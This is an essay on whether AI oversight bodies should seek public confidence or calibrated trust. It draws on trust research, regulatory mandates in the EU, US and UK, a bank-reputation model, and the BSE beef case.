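# Should AI oversight bodies aim at public confidence or at calibrated trust?

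## Public confidence, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

An AI oversight body regulates, tests or reviews AI systems, or the companies that build them, on the public's behalf. Some are regulators with legal powers, such as the national authorities that enforce the European Union's AI Act. Others are government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but cannot ban them. There are also private evaluators, such as METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do. People often say these bodies should build public trust.

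Suppose a regulator approves a system that reads chest X-rays for hospitals. Eight months later, the regulator's staff discover that the system misses one kind of tumour far too often in patients with old lung scars, and that nobody noticed because the regulator's own test before approval included hardly any such patients. The regulator warns the hospitals at once, then has to decide what to tell the public. It could announce both the fault and its own mistake, announce only the fault, or wait six weeks and announce that the developer has repaired the system. The hospitals know the same facts in every case, so the choice depends on what the public should come to believe about the software, the company and the regulator.

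### The terms

Public confidence is how far people expect a body, or the thing it oversees, to perform well, whether or not they have good reason to. Polls can measure it. Trust also involves taking a risk on that expectation. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, start from management scholars' 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, even if you cannot monitor them. A patient who tells a pollster that X-ray software is excellent, but insists that a doctor also read the X-ray, has confidence in the software without trusting it.

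Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. It means being competent, honest and reliable in a specific task. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill shows why the task matters with the example of a schoolteacher she would trust to teach the youngest class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, which means it is high where performance is good and low where it is poor. Liebherr and colleagues define the match for one user, one system and one scenario at a time, and count trust in a system as calibrated overall only if the match holds for all users and all scenarios. This standard is demanding, and an average can mislead about whether it is met. If half the public trust a regulator far too much and the other half far too little, the average level of trust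 may be correct even though no individual's trust is calibrated.

Trusting too much and trusting too little are both common errors outside AI. O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each. Ordinary savers and experienced professionals handed billions to the financier Bernard Madoff, who was running a fraud. Some parents, particularly in Germany and the UK, refused the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles. A general campaign for more trust would have helped those parents' children but increased the losses of Madoff's clients.

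Distrust is therefore sometimes the correct result. In *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Maggetti (2026) uses a grid to classify trust and distrust as warranted or unwarranted. Trusting a trustworthy AI system and distrusting an untrustworthy one are warranted, while the other two combinations are unwarranted. An official who only counts how many people trust the system would record warranted distrust as a failure and unwarranted trust as a success. The grid oversimplifies by treating trustworthiness as a matter of yes or no, since the X-ray system is trustworthy for most lungs but not for scarred ones.

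### The system, the developer and the overseer

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in at least three different things, and people rely on each of them for a different job. In the X-ray case the possible errors look like this:

| Object of trust | What people rely on it for | Trust too high | Trust too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI system | Reading scans correctly | Doctors stop checking scans of scarred lungs | Doctors ignore it on ordinary scans, where it does well |
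| The developer | Reporting faults and repairing them | Hospitals accept the company's accuracy figures unchecked | Hospitals refuse a repair that works |
| The oversight body | Catching faults, and telling the public about them | Patients take approval as proof of safety for everyone | Patients disregard a correct warning |

People can misjudge the software, the company and the regulator in any combination. Suppose the software reads ordinary scans well, the company knew about the weak spot and kept quiet, and the regulator found it by following up on its own approvals. A patient with ordinary lungs who likes the software, admires the company and thinks the regulator is useless is right about the software and wrong about the other two. A single figure for "trust in AI" would not show these differences.

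Surveys suggest that people's attitudes to AI are separate from their attitudes to the institutions around it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) compares Denmark and Romania using an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 41% of Danes and 45% of Romanians were willing to trust AI. With about 1,000 respondents in each country, this gap could be due to chance. The two countries clearly differed on governance, and half or more of the Romanians lacked confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. Confidence in a government as a user of AI is not the same as confidence in a regulator, so the comparison shows only that attitudes to the technology and to the institutions around it can differ. It does not show whose attitudes are accurate.

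Distrust of institutions may raise trust in machines. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a study of World Values Survey data from 24 countries, describes two possible reasons for viewing AI favourably. Some people may trust institutions to govern it, while others may think officials are corrupt or incompetent and hope a machine will do better. The survey data cannot distinguish between these reasons, but the paper cites an experiment on content moderation in which people with less trust in humans had more trust in AI. If the second reason is common, a rise in public confidence in AI could reflect distrust of the bodies that oversee it.

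Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, distinguish the trustworthiness of the algorithm, of the people who use it to make decisions, and of the institutions that regulate it. They do not list the company that built the algorithm separately. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, thinks omissions of this kind do harm. Calling an AI system "trustworthy" is convenient because engineers can write standards for a system and auditors can check whether it meets them. But the label draws attention away from the corporation behind the system and the power that corporation holds over the people who depend on it.

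### What a body could aim at

An oversight body that has specified whose trust it means, and trust in what, still needs an aim. The three serious options are to raise public confidence, to be trustworthy and let trust follow, and to help the public's trust rise and fall with performance.

An oversight body has a respectable reason to aim at raising confidence. Its warnings only work if people believe them, sometimes within hours, when there may be no time to lay out the evidence. Unwarranted distrust also does harm, as the measles case shows. But this aim would lead the X-ray regulator to choose whichever announcement left confidence highest, so its honesty would depend on how likely it thought it was to be caught. It might admit to the inadequate test if journalists were likely to find out, but would otherwise stay silent.

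O'Neill rejects the aim of increasing public trust. She argues that three common views in public debate are mistaken: that trust has declined, that we should have more of it, and that we should rebuild it. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, and misplaced trust is valuable mainly to swindlers. She therefore thinks we should want "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". We cannot rebuild trust ourselves, because other people give it. We can only be trustworthy and provide evidence of it that others can use.

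O'Neill judges whether someone is trustworthy in a particular matter by asking whether they are competent, honest and reliable, and they must be all three. Some of her friends are competent and honest, but she would not ask them to post a letter because they forget. Others sincerely overrate what they can do. For the X-ray regulator, these criteria separate competence from honesty, which a confidence score combines. The inadequate test before approval is evidence against the regulator's competence, while what it now says about that test is evidence about its honesty. A full account would give the public good reason to trust the regulator's testing less and its statements more.

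She has a low opinion of polls. Sensible people asked whether they trust fishmongers would reply "To do what?", and might add that they trust some and not others. Polls leave out these distinctions. She cites one from 2007 in which 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Such figures record attitudes to a type of person but don't show which doctor or journalist deserves belief. However, she uses polls inconsistently. In the lecture on audit, she relies on them as evidence that trust declined during the decades in which accountability grew stricter, while in the TEDx talk she finds little sign of decline in them. Her argument about the aim does not depend on whether trust has been rising or falling.

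The decline matters more to anyone who hopes that a body can simply do good work and let trust follow. This second aim is appealingly modest. The X-ray regulator would publish the whole story because the public is owed it, regardless of the polls. But a regulator that catches every serious fault may still not be trusted if it publishes the details in documents that nobody outside the industry can read. O'Neill makes the same complaint about institutional reports, and thinks that accountability systems can reduce trust if they improve performance without producing usable evidence. She therefore adds a duty to communicate, which brings her close to the third aim.

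A body that wants trust to track performance would tell the public about the fault and the inadequate test. To help people use this information, it would explain which patients the fault affects, how much worse the system performs for them, and which other approvals relied on the same kind of test. If confidence in those approvals then fell, the regulator would count this as a success, provided that the approvals really were weaker than people had thought. But the regulator also has to be competent. If it approved everything and everyone knew this, public trust in it would be perfectly calibrated, but it would protect no one.

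The 2026 article *Worthy of Trust? AI Governance and the Role of (Dis)Trust*, by Madalina Busuioc of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Martino Maggetti of the University of Lausanne, applies the argument to AI. As Flanders and Nungsari summarise it, the article opposes making maximum trust an unqualified goal of governance and favours calibrated trust that rests on vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) give the reasoning at more length in *Worthy of Trust?*, their call for a conference panel of the same name. They observe that much of the research on citizens' attitudes to AI looks for "levers" that raise trust. They trace this to an interest in getting people to accept and use the technology, which can be pursued without checking whether it works. Using these levers regardless of a system's performance would produce what they call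 "manufactured trust", which is inflated and does not reflect the system's quality. The danger is acute in government, because public agencies have already relied on poor AI systems in decisions that matter a great deal to people.

Busuioc and Maggetti also defend a measure of distrust. They accept that unconditional distrust of AI in the public sector could undermine legitimate and effective government, but argue that "healthy skepticism" helps to keep the development and use of AI fair, transparent and accountable. The only workable way to judge how much scepticism is healthy seems to be by how well the system performs, so trust still has to be calibrated. They are writing mostly about the AI systems that governments use, but Maggetti's article on reciprocal trust helps extend the point to the overseers themselves. It draws on research into public governance which holds that regulators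 do best when they elicit "watchful trust", in which people rely on the regulator and keep an eye on it.

### From machines to institutions

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on automation, such as autopilots and factory control systems. Its standard statement is Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*, which describes two mistakes people make with such machines. Misuse is relying on a machine in conditions it cannot handle, and disuse is rejecting a machine that would have done the job. Either can compromise safety, so designers should aim for appropriate reliance, which is not always more reliance. People use trust to decide when to let a complicated machine run, because nobody can fully understand how it works.

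Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the machine's capability. It is low if people trust two machines almost equally when one is far better. Specificity, the engineering version of O'Neill's question "To do what?", is whether a person trusts a particular part of the machine, or trusts it at a particular moment, rather than only trusting it as a whole. A doctor who relies on X-ray software for ordinary lungs but checks its results on scarred ones has highly specific trust.

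According to the review by Liebherr and colleagues, some studies of trust in machines found that users reacted more to a drop in reliability than to an equal improvement, and that false alarms damaged trust more than misses did. If the same were true of regulators, a cautious regulator could lose more trust than a lax one, because it raises more false alarms and has fewer misses. But institutions differ from machines in ways that directly affect trust, so the findings may not apply to them.

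One difference is that an operator watches the machine succeed or fail many times a day, while most people will never deal with an AI regulator and could not follow its technical work if they did. O'Neill's lecture on audit treats this lack of repeated dealings as the central difficulty of trust in public life, because it leaves people needing indirect evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. Auditors and inspectors can provide that evidence, though not always well. Targets can distort the work they measure, and simple scores such as school league tables achieve clarity by relying on assumptions that few experts accept.

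Reliance on an institution is also hard to withdraw. A patient cannot choose another regulator the way a pilot can switch off the autopilot, and Maggetti observes that people can rarely opt out of AI in the public sector without serious disadvantage. Someone who distrusts an oversight body has to act on that distrust indirectly, by asking for a second opinion, complaining, or pressing legislators for stricter rules. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether trust is calibrated just by observing who stops relying on the body. They have to measure both trust and the body's performance, then compute the average gap between them (the calibration error). Performance is much harder to measure than trust.

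The largest difference between a regulator and an autopilot is that the regulator writes much of the evidence about itself and decides what to include. O'Neill points out that the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a deception that anyone can detect fails at once. The public's other judgements of a regulator therefore depend on its honesty, which is hardly an issue with an autopilot. If the regulator leaves its inadequate test out of the announcement, patients will misjudge its competence too, through no fault of their own. Some statutes make public confidence one of the regulator's objectives, which gives the people who draft the announcement a reason to omit the test.

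## Why oversight bodies are told to secure public confidence

Since April 2010, Ofqual, which regulates exams and qualifications in England, has had an objective under section 128 of the *Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009* to "promote public confidence in regulated qualifications and regulated assessment arrangements". The section does not require that confidence to be deserved, but it includes other duties that concern performance. Qualifications must reliably indicate what students know and can do, and comparable qualifications must indicate a consistent level of attainment. Ofqual must also secure value for money and promote awareness of the range and benefits of qualifications, but section 128 does not require it to promote awareness of their weaknesses.

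The *Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009) give the government's reason, which is that qualifications should be trusted as well as reliable. This is sensible up to a point, since an accurate grade doesn't help a student if employers and universities ignore it. But if Ofqual discovers that an exam board has marked a paper badly, publishing the error would help to maintain standards and might lower confidence. Section 128 lists the objectives without ranking them, so Ofqual has to settle such conflicts itself, as it did in 2020 when an algorithm replaced cancelled exams.

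### From confidence to integrity in financial regulation

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks until 2013, had a similar duty. Section 3 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gave it a "market confidence objective" of "maintaining confidence" in the financial system. Neither this duty nor Ofqual's was about confidence in the regulator itself. Unlike Ofqual's duty, which names the public, the FSA's did not specify whether the confidence that mattered was that of savers, other banks or foreign investors. Ofqual also has to promote confidence, which a regulator can do from any starting point, whereas the FSA had to maintain it and so would fail whenever confidence dropped, usually because of bad news.

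Parliament changed the FSA's objectives twice after the banking crisis of 2007–08. In April 2010 it added a duty to help protect and enhance the stability of the financial system. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, justified even this objective in terms of confidence. In its notes to the Act, *Financial Services Act 2010* (2010), it called stability "a fundamental component of maintaining confidence in the financial system". The same Act ended the FSA's objective of promoting public understanding of finance and had it set up a separate education body to do that work. The new body had to have regard to the importance of maintaining confidence in the system, so it had to consider how helping the public judge financial products might affect that confidence.

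The *Financial Services Act 2012* removed the confidence objective. It renamed the FSA the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and gave the job of keeping banks safe and sound to a new Prudential Regulation Authority. The FCA's overall task was to make sure financial markets function well, and under that it had to protect consumers, promote competition and protect the "integrity" of the financial system. The Act's definition of integrity covers soundness, stability and resilience, freedom from financial crime and market abuse, orderly markets, and transparency in how prices form. An inspector could in principle check each of these without measuring anyone's confidence.

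HM Treasury's *Post Legislative Scrutiny* (2021) attributes the reform to poor coordination between the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA. The FSA's responsibilities had been too broad for it to focus on the stability of firms, and nobody was responsible for the link between the stability of single firms and that of the whole system. A key aim was to give the new conduct regulator a more focused set of objectives. These are reasons for a shorter list of duties, but they don't show that Parliament had learned that confidence is a dangerous aim, that the confidence objective had led the FSA to hide anything, or that its successors became franker without it. The episode does show that Parliament could define a major regulator's work by the state of what it regulates, in a sector where confidence matters more than almost anywhere else.

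### What the AI mandates ask for

Official mandates on AI in the European Union, the United States and Britain are less direct than Ofqual's. The purpose of the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 1*, is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which simplified the Act in July 2026, did not change this purpose.

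The Act therefore aims at uptake and at safety. In Article 1, "trustworthy" describes the AI that people should take up, and the article sets no target for what they think of it. But uptake can work as an informal confidence target, because people who doubt a system are slow to adopt it. An authority could cite rising use as evidence that the Act was succeeding, even if users couldn't tell a good system from a bad one. The 2026 regulation also relaxed a rule that might have helped them tell the difference. Companies that supply or use AI once had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The EU justified the change by saying that the stricter duty burdened companies, particularly small ones.

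Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute make a more basic criticism in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), arguing that the EU conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A regulator might reasonably accept that the X-ray software from the first section is weak on scarred lungs, because overall it prevents more deaths than it causes. A patient with scarred lungs still should not trust it to read their scan. Officials judge whether a risk is acceptable by its total effect on everyone, but whether a system is trustworthy depends on the person and the task. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also doubt that the EU can engineer citizens' trust, and warn that actual trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are. In the Act's defence, a law has to set some threshold, and inspectors can enforce a limit on risk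 more easily than a standard of trustworthiness. That is a good reason to regulate by acceptable risk, but it does not justify calling every system that passes "trustworthy".

In the United States, the main document on the federal government's own use of AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum also known as M-25-21. It tells agencies to speed up their use of AI and to prioritize innovation, governance and public trust. Russell Vought wrote it as director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. The memorandum covers how agencies use AI themselves, not how they regulate its use by others.

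The part of the memorandum on fostering public trust consists of safety practices. Where an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely impact, have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review that assessment, and monitor the system once it is in use. Staff need training, and people affected should be able to get a human review and to appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, and it must publish a summary of each waiver with the reasons. These requirements are close to O'Neill's advice to be trustworthy and to provide evidence of it. When the White House (2025) announced the policy, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information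 Officer spoke more loosely of "increasing public trust through the Federal use of AI", as if trust would come from using AI rather than from the safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission "to minimise surprise", for Britain and for people everywhere, when AI suddenly improves. Of all these mandates, this one is the closest to a goal of calibration, because people are surprised when events differ from their expectations, although it concerns expectations about AI and not about the institute. The paper also ruled out some of the easier ways of producing confidence by saying that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would communicate clearly about the limits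 of its tests. It described wider use of AI as a hoped-for result, for which safer AI would "pave the way".

The mission has since narrowed. Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, renamed the institute in February 2025. His statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), tied its work to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and presented controlling those risks as a condition of the prosperity AI could bring. By June 2026 the institute described its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. This safety aim gives the institute little reason to flatter the public. But it also makes governments the audience, so accurate public understanding is at most a by-product.

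### When a loss of confidence does the harm

Officials who want public confidence often have a good reason, because losing it can itself do damage. Banks are the standard example. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how one bank's failure can bring down an unrelated bank only because the two share a regulator.

In the model, people can put their money in a safe store, which pays a modest return, or in a bank, which invests it in a project. Sound bankers monitor their projects, which makes the projects more likely to succeed. Unsound bankers can't, and their projects are worth less on average than the safe store. Depositors can't tell the two kinds of banker apart, so they rely on the regulator, which screens bankers before licensing them. More than half of the banks licensed by a regulator that is good at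 screening are sound, compared with only half for a bad one. Nobody, including the regulator, knows which kind it is. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the probability that it is good, which Morrison and White call its reputation.

The regulator licenses one bank for the first period and another for the second. The banks have not lent to each other, and their projects are unrelated. If the first bank fails, depositors lower their estimate of the regulator, and therefore of the second bank, because the same regulator licensed both. If their estimate of the second bank falls far enough, they choose the safe store instead, and the bank closes for lack of deposits.

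This closure can be a loss to society. Bankers have to keep part of the profit, or they would have no incentive to monitor. Depositors therefore receive only part of what the bank produces and ignore the rest when they decide whether to stay. Within a range of reputations, depositors will not fund banks that are still worth having.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A regulator is competent with probability 0.5. Banks fail with probability 0.05 under a competent regulator and 0.20 under a poor one, so before anything happens the expected failure rate is 0.125. Then one bank fails. The probability that the regulator is competent becomes

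(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.2

and the expected failure rate of the other banks becomes

(0.2 × 0.05) + (0.8 × 0.20) = 0.17.

If depositors leave when the expected rate reaches 0.15, the single failure has caused a run on the rest. Suppose also that, counting everyone's interests, banks are worth keeping until the rate reaches 0.175. The outcome then depends on the regulator's reputation before the failure:

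| Belief in competence, before and after one failure | Expected failure rate of other banks, before and after | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4, then 0.14 | 0.14, then 0.179 | Depositors leave, and society is better off |
| 0.5, then 0.2 | 0.125, then 0.17 | Depositors leave, and society is worse off |
| 0.8, then 0.5 | 0.08, then 0.125 | Depositors stay |

The middle row is awkward for anyone who favours calibrated trust, because accurate beliefs can lead to a worse result than flattering ones. These depositors have drawn the conclusion that the evidence supports, without panicking, and the harm follows because what is best for each of them differs from what is best for everyone.

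In Morrison and White's model, the regulator then audits the first bank before its project finishes. If the audit shows that the bank is unsound, the regulator can close it and recover some of the money. Considered alone, closing such a bank is always better than leaving it open, but depositors learn from the closure that the regulator licensed a bad bank. A regulator whose reputation would survive this should close the bank. One with a weaker reputation has to weigh the money lost by leaving the bad bank open against the value of keeping the second bank. Its best choice may be to say nothing, which is the private forbearance of the paper's title.

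Suppose, again with invented figures, that closing the bad bank would recover £80 million, while leaving it open would return £70 million on average. Staying silent therefore costs £10 million. The regulator should still stay silent if the second bank is worth £15 million more to society than the safe store, even after allowing for what the regulator has just learned about its own screening. But suppose the bad bank's eventual failure would cause the run anyway, and the bank has an even chance of surviving. Silence then saves the second bank only half the time, which is worth £7.5 million, less than the £10 million cost, so the regulator should close the bad bank. In some conditions the gamble is worth taking, and Morrison and White call this "gambling for resurrection". Secure forbearance, where the second bank survives even if the first one fails, requires that closing a bank damages the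 regulator's reputation more than letting it fail would. This happens when good and bad regulators are about equally skilled at auditing, because finding the bad bank then does little to make up for having licensed it.

Even in this model, secrecy makes depositors less willing to lend, because they know the regulator might be propping up a bad bank. When the regulator's reputation is low, depositors will lend only if the law forces it to reveal what it finds, and Morrison and White recommend transparency in that case. They think secrecy can be better when the regulator's reputation is moderate. When its reputation is very strong, secrecy makes no difference, because the regulator closes bad banks anyway.

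Much depends on the regulator's motives. Morrison and White assume that it cares only about total output, not its own career. They contrast this with a 1993 model by Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, in which the regulator protects its reputation for selfish reasons and forbearance is never the best policy. The two regulators look alike from the outside, since both keep quiet about a bad bank and would say, if caught, that they did it for the sake of stability. Morrison and White's model also leaves out deposit insurance. They accept that insurance or higher capital requirements would make managing a regulator's reputation less important, but they expect some reason to do so would remain because those measures are costly.

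Morrison and White's evidence from real banks is suggestive at best. In September 2007 the Bank of England announced that it would provide emergency funding to Northern Rock, and depositors ran. Two other large British banks, HBOS and RBS, received secret loans and suffered no such run. When the loans came to light, the politician Vince Cable called the secrecy a "shocking cover-up", but Morrison and White think it was necessary and did good. The banks differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show that secrecy prevented a run. Morrison and White also report that silence failed at Continental Illinois. American regulators knew about the bank's problems for some time and did little to restrain it. When depositors ran in May 1984, the regulator publicly denied having sought assistance for the bank, but the government still had to rescue it publicly.

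### Refusing useful technology and ignoring rules

Confidence can also matter because people without it refuse things that would help them. As in the bank example, opting out also affects others, because the parents who turned down the measles vaccine put other people's children at risk as well as their own.

With AI the question is usually what people refuse. Suppose that 1,000 patients have lung tumours, 900 of them in ordinary lungs and 100 in scarred ones. Doctors who rely on the X-ray software find 95% of the tumours in ordinary lungs and 60% of those in scarred lungs. Doctors working alone find 85% and 80%. These figures are invented, but they show what is at stake:

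| How doctors use the software | Tumours found |
| --- | --- |
| For everyone | 915 |
| For no one | 845 |
| For ordinary lungs only | 935 |

Doctors who trust the software even where it performs badly find 70 more tumours than doctors who refuse to use it, and doctors who trust it only where it performs well find more still. The case for protecting confidence is therefore strongest when the regulator cannot explain where the software fails, and doctors who hear of the fault will stop using it altogether. If doctors can understand and apply a one-sentence warning about scarred lungs, the regulator does better by giving it.

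People may also ignore the rules of a regulator they think incompetent. Suppose the X-ray regulator requires a second doctor to read every scan of a scarred lung. It cannot watch every hospital, so it depends on doctors believing that the rule has a point. If they lose confidence in the regulator, it may become less effective for that reason alone. Too much confidence is also a problem, because a hospital that thinks the regulator never misses anything has little reason to run its own checks.

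Bodies without legal powers depend on cooperation even more. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned for companies to share information with Britain's institute voluntarily, and wrote that this "requires a trusted actor". But a company only needs to expect the institute to test competently and protect commercial secrets. The public needs to know that the institute will disclose bad test results, and a company might well prefer that it didn't. An evaluator could therefore gain developers' trust in a way that gives the public reason to stop trusting it.

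### How far AI resembles a bank run

AI oversight shares the feature that drives Morrison and White's result. If a dangerous system passes an inadequate test, people have reason to doubt every other system that passed it. A new AI regulator may also be in the middle of their range, where secrecy helps most, because its record is too short for its reputation to survive a serious failure. But Morrison and White's two banks were otherwise unconnected, whereas many AI products are built on the same few models. A fault in one product may therefore be present in others, and in that case a well-informed public official might want people to avoid those too.

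Withdrawal works differently. A bank needs deposits to operate, and in the model it closes without them. When one hospital stops using the X-ray software, the software reads scans just as well for the next hospital. A developer that loses enough customers may stop maintaining its product, but this is likely to take months, which gives the regulator time to explain what went wrong and check what else is affected. The patient who refuses a good system also suffers most of the harm, whereas depositors ignore benefits to other people. Some uses of AI are more like the bank. Software that detects disease outbreaks works better with data from more hospitals, so each hospital that leaves makes it less useful to the rest.

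The resemblance is stronger when there is nothing to fall back on. Depositors in the model can always use the safe store, and a hospital with enough radiologists can go back to having them read every scan. But if a hospital has let its radiologists go and its doctors lose confidence in the software, scans will go unread the next day, and the regulator will face something like a banker's emergency. The argument for protecting confidence therefore becomes stronger as people come to depend on AI, and weaker if regulators make sure that hospitals keep an alternative.

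Silence also does more harm with AI. In the model, leaving a bad bank open wastes a sum of money that the regulator can estimate. Leaving a dangerous AI system in use injures people, and when the regulator first finds a fault, it may be unable to estimate how many. In the X-ray case, the closest equivalent to a secret rescue is to warn the hospitals at once and tell the public six weeks later, after the repair. The private warning protects new patients, so this secrecy is more defensible than letting the fault continue. But it doesn't help patients with scarred lungs who have already had a clear result and don't know they need another scan. It also leaves the regulator's other approvals looking as sound as before, though some rested on the same kind of test.

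Bank regulators have found another way to stop doubts from spreading. During the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve tested the banks and published the results, including those of banks that failed the test and had to raise more capital. Depositors and investors could then judge each bank by its own results instead of its regulator's reputation. Morrison and White add that publishing such results does no good while private investors have too little money to step in. An AI regulator could likewise retest every system it approved using the inadequate test and publish the results. Some sound systems would lose users in the meantime, which is the harm the model identifies. The size of that harm depends on how long the retesting takes and whether doctors can read the scans themselves until it is finished.

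## How a confidence target can lead a body to understate risk

Before a regulator publishes a report on a fault, its staff decide what to investigate, how to summarise the uncertainty, what to include, how to word it and when to release it. All of these decisions leave room for judgement. If a statute or a minister rewards the regulator for high public confidence, its staff have a reason to understate the risk each time.

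Suppose the X-ray regulator approved eleven other products using the same kind of inadequate test. It could re-examine all of them, or treat the missed tumours as an isolated problem. If it doesn't re-examine them, it will have no findings to hide, and everything it publishes later may be honest. A confidence target is therefore hardest to detect when it influences the decision whether to investigate.

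Suppose the staff collect scans from 20 patients with scarred lungs and confirmed tumours, and find that the software missed 8 of the tumours. The best estimate of the miss rate is 40%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. In the invented figures used earlier, doctors working alone miss 20% of such tumours. The staff could report that the software probably misses twice as many tumours as doctors do, and perhaps three times as many. Or they could report that the data are consistent with the software doing as well as a doctor, since 20% is just inside the interval. Both summaries are true, but few patients would realise that they describe the same scans.

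The staff then choose what to publish. They might give the estimate in a technical annex and leave it out of the press release, or leave the regulator's own inadequate test out of both. They also choose when to publish, and if they wait for the repair, the announcement becomes good news. Waiting can be reasonable, because another month might bring 60 more scans, but someone who wants a quieter news day will ask for the same delay. Finally, they choose the wording. "The software is safe when used as instructed" is true once the instructions exclude scarred lungs, but it would mislead a patient with scarred lungs who had a clear scan last spring.

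Small adjustments add up. If five people in turn each reduce the apparent danger by a tenth, the published estimate is 59% of the original. A miss rate of 40% would be reported as about 24%, close to the doctors' own rate.

None of these five people necessarily lied. To lie is to say something you believe is false. Officials can also mislead by omission, saying only true things but leaving out something they know would change the reader's mind. Or they can be sincerely overconfident, and surer of what they report than their evidence allows. The patient is equally misinformed in each case, but an investigator would need different evidence. A memo showing what an official knew can prove a lie. To prove a misleading omission, the investigator also has to show that the missing fact mattered to readers. Overconfidence leaves no incriminating memo, and penalties for lying don't reduce it. A confidence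 target can encourage overconfidence without anyone intending it, if managers keep sending back alarming drafts and approving reassuring ones.

### When silence pays

A simple rule shows when a body that cares only about confidence would gain by withholding bad news. It is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers from real regulators. Silence pays when

G > δqL

where G is the confidence the body keeps now by staying silent, q is the chance that someone else exposes the matter, L is the extra confidence it loses if they do, and δ is the weight it gives to the future. L is an extra loss because it counts only the damage beyond what the body would have suffered by disclosing the news itself.

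Let G = 6, L = 24 and δ = 0.8. If q = 0.2, the expected loss from silence is 0.8 × 0.2 × 24 = 3.84, which is less than 6, so the body does better by staying silent. If q = 0.4, the expected loss is 7.68, so it does better by disclosing. The two choices are equal at q = 6 / (0.8 × 24) = 0.3125. The body will therefore keep a secret that has a 30% chance of coming out, even though it would lose four times as much confidence from exposure as it preserves by staying silent.

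One might expect a stronger confidence target to make silence more attractive by increasing G. But if the body cares twice as much about confidence, it also cares twice as much about losing it later. G and L both double, and the break-even point stays where it was. A stronger target makes a difference only when the body cares about something else as well, such as the patients. Suppose it counts the harm that silence does to them as a cost of 3, in the same units:

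| Chance of exposure | Weight on confidence | Gain from silence | Cost of silence, including harm to patients | Better choice for the body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Normal | 6 | 6.84 | Disclose |
| 0.2 | Doubled | 12 | 10.68 | Stay silent |
| 0.4 | Normal | 6 | 10.68 | Disclose |
| 0.4 | Doubled | 12 | 18.36 | Disclose |

The stronger target makes the body hide a failure that outsiders would probably miss, and gives it even more reason to admit one that they would probably find. Such a body could build up a good record of candour by admitting only failures that would probably have come out anyway. A target can also make the body give less weight to the future, which amounts to a lower δ. For example, if a minister judges the body on an annual poll, a loss of confidence three years from now hardly matters to it.

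Real officials do not do this arithmetic, and they may be wrong about every quantity in it. In particular, they may overestimate how much an admission would reduce public confidence, which experiments can test.

### Britain's reassurances about beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that became an epidemic in British cattle in the 1980s. It spread through cattle feed that contained recycled animal protein. The government knew that BSE endangered cattle but not whether it endangered people. One reason for hope was that BSE might behave like scrapie, a similar disease that sheep have had for centuries with no known harm to the people who eat them.

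By 24 February 1988, ministers knew that some civil servants were worried about a possible link between BSE and human health. The government did not share those concerns with the public, as the agriculture minister Nick Brown told Parliament (Hansard, 2001). It did introduce precautions to protect people as well as cattle, which the public inquiry led by Lord Phillips later judged sensible, though not always timely or properly enforced. Meanwhile, ministers and officials repeatedly told people that beef was safe to eat.

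On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught BSE. The human form of the disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), had killed 86 people in Britain by February 2001.

According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government did not conceal the growing scientific knowledge that cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie. But it never told the public that the perceived likelihood of human infection had changed. People could have learned of the new research, but they would have needed some expertise to see what it implied about beef, so the government withheld the information that most of them could have used.

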